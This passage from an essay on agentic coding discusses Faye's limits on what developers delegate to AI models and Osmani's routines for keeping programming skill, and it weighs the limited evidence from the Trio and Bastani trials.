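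Faye sets limits on the developer as well as the code, and *Full agentic coding corrodes the very skills it needs to work*, Kew's AI-drafted summary of Faye's essay, lists two of them. Developers should never generate more than they can review in one sitting, and they shouldn't delegate anything they couldn't do themselves, except to learn from it. Faye has seen people use a model's answers without checking them because the work was outside their expertise. Faye also recommends regular periods without AI tools, according to a correction mpt.solutions added after Faye objected to its description of the essay as a call to type code by hand.

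The rule against delegating unfamiliar work is too strict when there is a good way to check the result. A developer who couldn't write a video decoder can still compare its output with an existing decoder's. When no such comparison exists, as with the shop's business accounts, judging a design takes nearly the same knowledge as producing it, and Faye's rule makes more sense. mpt.solutions suggests imagining that an agent works alone for three weeks with only the team's code, tests, rules and review process. If the developer couldn't defend the resulting code, it agrees that Faye's limits are the right precaution until the team has better checks.

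### Routines for keeping skill

Osmani (2026), in *Don't Outsource the Learning*, would delegate repetitive code and throwaway scripts without trying to learn from them. For other work, Osmani suggests six routines:

- Write down a guess about the cause of a problem before asking the model.
- In unfamiliar territory, ask for an explanation and the alternatives before asking for code.
- Use a learning mode, in which the model asks questions and stops for the developer to write code.
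- Criticize the model's code as if a junior colleague had submitted it.
- Occasionally rewrite a piece of the model's code from scratch.
- Ask the model to teach the concepts behind what it has just written.

In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) also advises newcomers to read each diff and predict what might fail. Osmani turns corrections into tests or automatic rules where possible, so that later agents benefit too.

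Osmani reports no test of these routines. Both posts cite Anthropic's Trio trial, in which people who chose to ask for explanations scored better, but Osmani acknowledges that a short study of one library isn't conclusive. The trial also gives no direct evidence on rewriting code from scratch or guessing the cause first. The school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues comes closer to testing guided help, but its students weren't programmers.

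A proper test would randomly assign working developers to follow the routines for several months and then have them debug and design without AI. It would also measure how much time the routines take. Osmani would rather ship 80% of the possible work and learn everything necessary than the reverse, but expects managers and customers to ask only about what a developer has shipped.
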